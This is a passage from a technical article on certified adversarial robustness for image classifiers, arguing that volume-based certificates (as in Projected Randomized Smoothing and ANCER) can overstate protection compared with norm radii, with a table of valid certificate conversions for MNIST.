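Doubling the radius of a 784-dimensional cube multiplies its volume by 2^784, or about 10^236. The ratios of 1.13 and 2.77 in the table correspond to volume ratios of about 10^42 and 10^347, and the 44-fold difference between the sampled radius and PROVEN's radius corresponds to about 10^1,288. Taking the 784th root makes these figures readable, but the same result can come from very different distributions of the gain over the pixels. If half the pixels have no effect on the classifier's answer, raising their bounds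 from 0.02 to 1 multiplies the geometric mean of all the bounds by about 7 without improving the other half.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports even larger factors. Its classifier first removes the directions in which training images vary least, then smooths what remains. Changes along the removed directions can't affect the answer, so the certified region extends across the whole range of valid images in those directions. The region's median volume was larger than the best competing method's by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Images in both sets have 3,072 pixel values, so these increases in volume are equivalent to multiplying the radius by 1.7 and 6.3.

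The certified 2-norm radii, however, were similar to those of standard smoothing, so the guarantee against an attacker who can change the image in any direction is about the same as before.

Pfrommer and colleagues argue that volume is the natural single number for a region that extends further in some directions than in others. They also show that the directions in which it extends further matter, because attacks confined to them fooled an unprotected network. But those attacks needed an infinity-norm limit about four times as large to succeed as often as unrestricted attacks, and volume gives these directions the same weight as the more vulnerable ones.

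Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter test alongside volume in *ANCER*, a method for smoothing with unequal noise. They call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. By this test, a box is better than a cube only if its smallest bound is at least the cube's radius. A box that only widens the cube's bounds on irrelevant pixels passes, but the two-pixel box above does not.

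A few conversions are valid for MNIST. All but the last two rows concern a single classifier, which may be smoothed or not.

| Known result | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm radius R | infinity-norm radius R/28 | any larger infinity-norm radius |
| Infinity-norm radius r | 2-norm radius r | 2-norm radius 28r |
| Box with bounds r_j | infinity-norm radius equal to the smallest r_j | infinity-norm radius equal to the geometric mean |
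| Volume alone | no positive radius | |
| Worst-case radius of a smoothed classifier | nothing about the old network | the same radius for the old network |
| Old network fails on at most a share p of uniform noise of radius b, counting all rivals (p below 0.5) | infinity-norm radius 2b(1 − (0.5 + p)^(1/784)) for the vote under that noise | worst-case radius b for either classifier |
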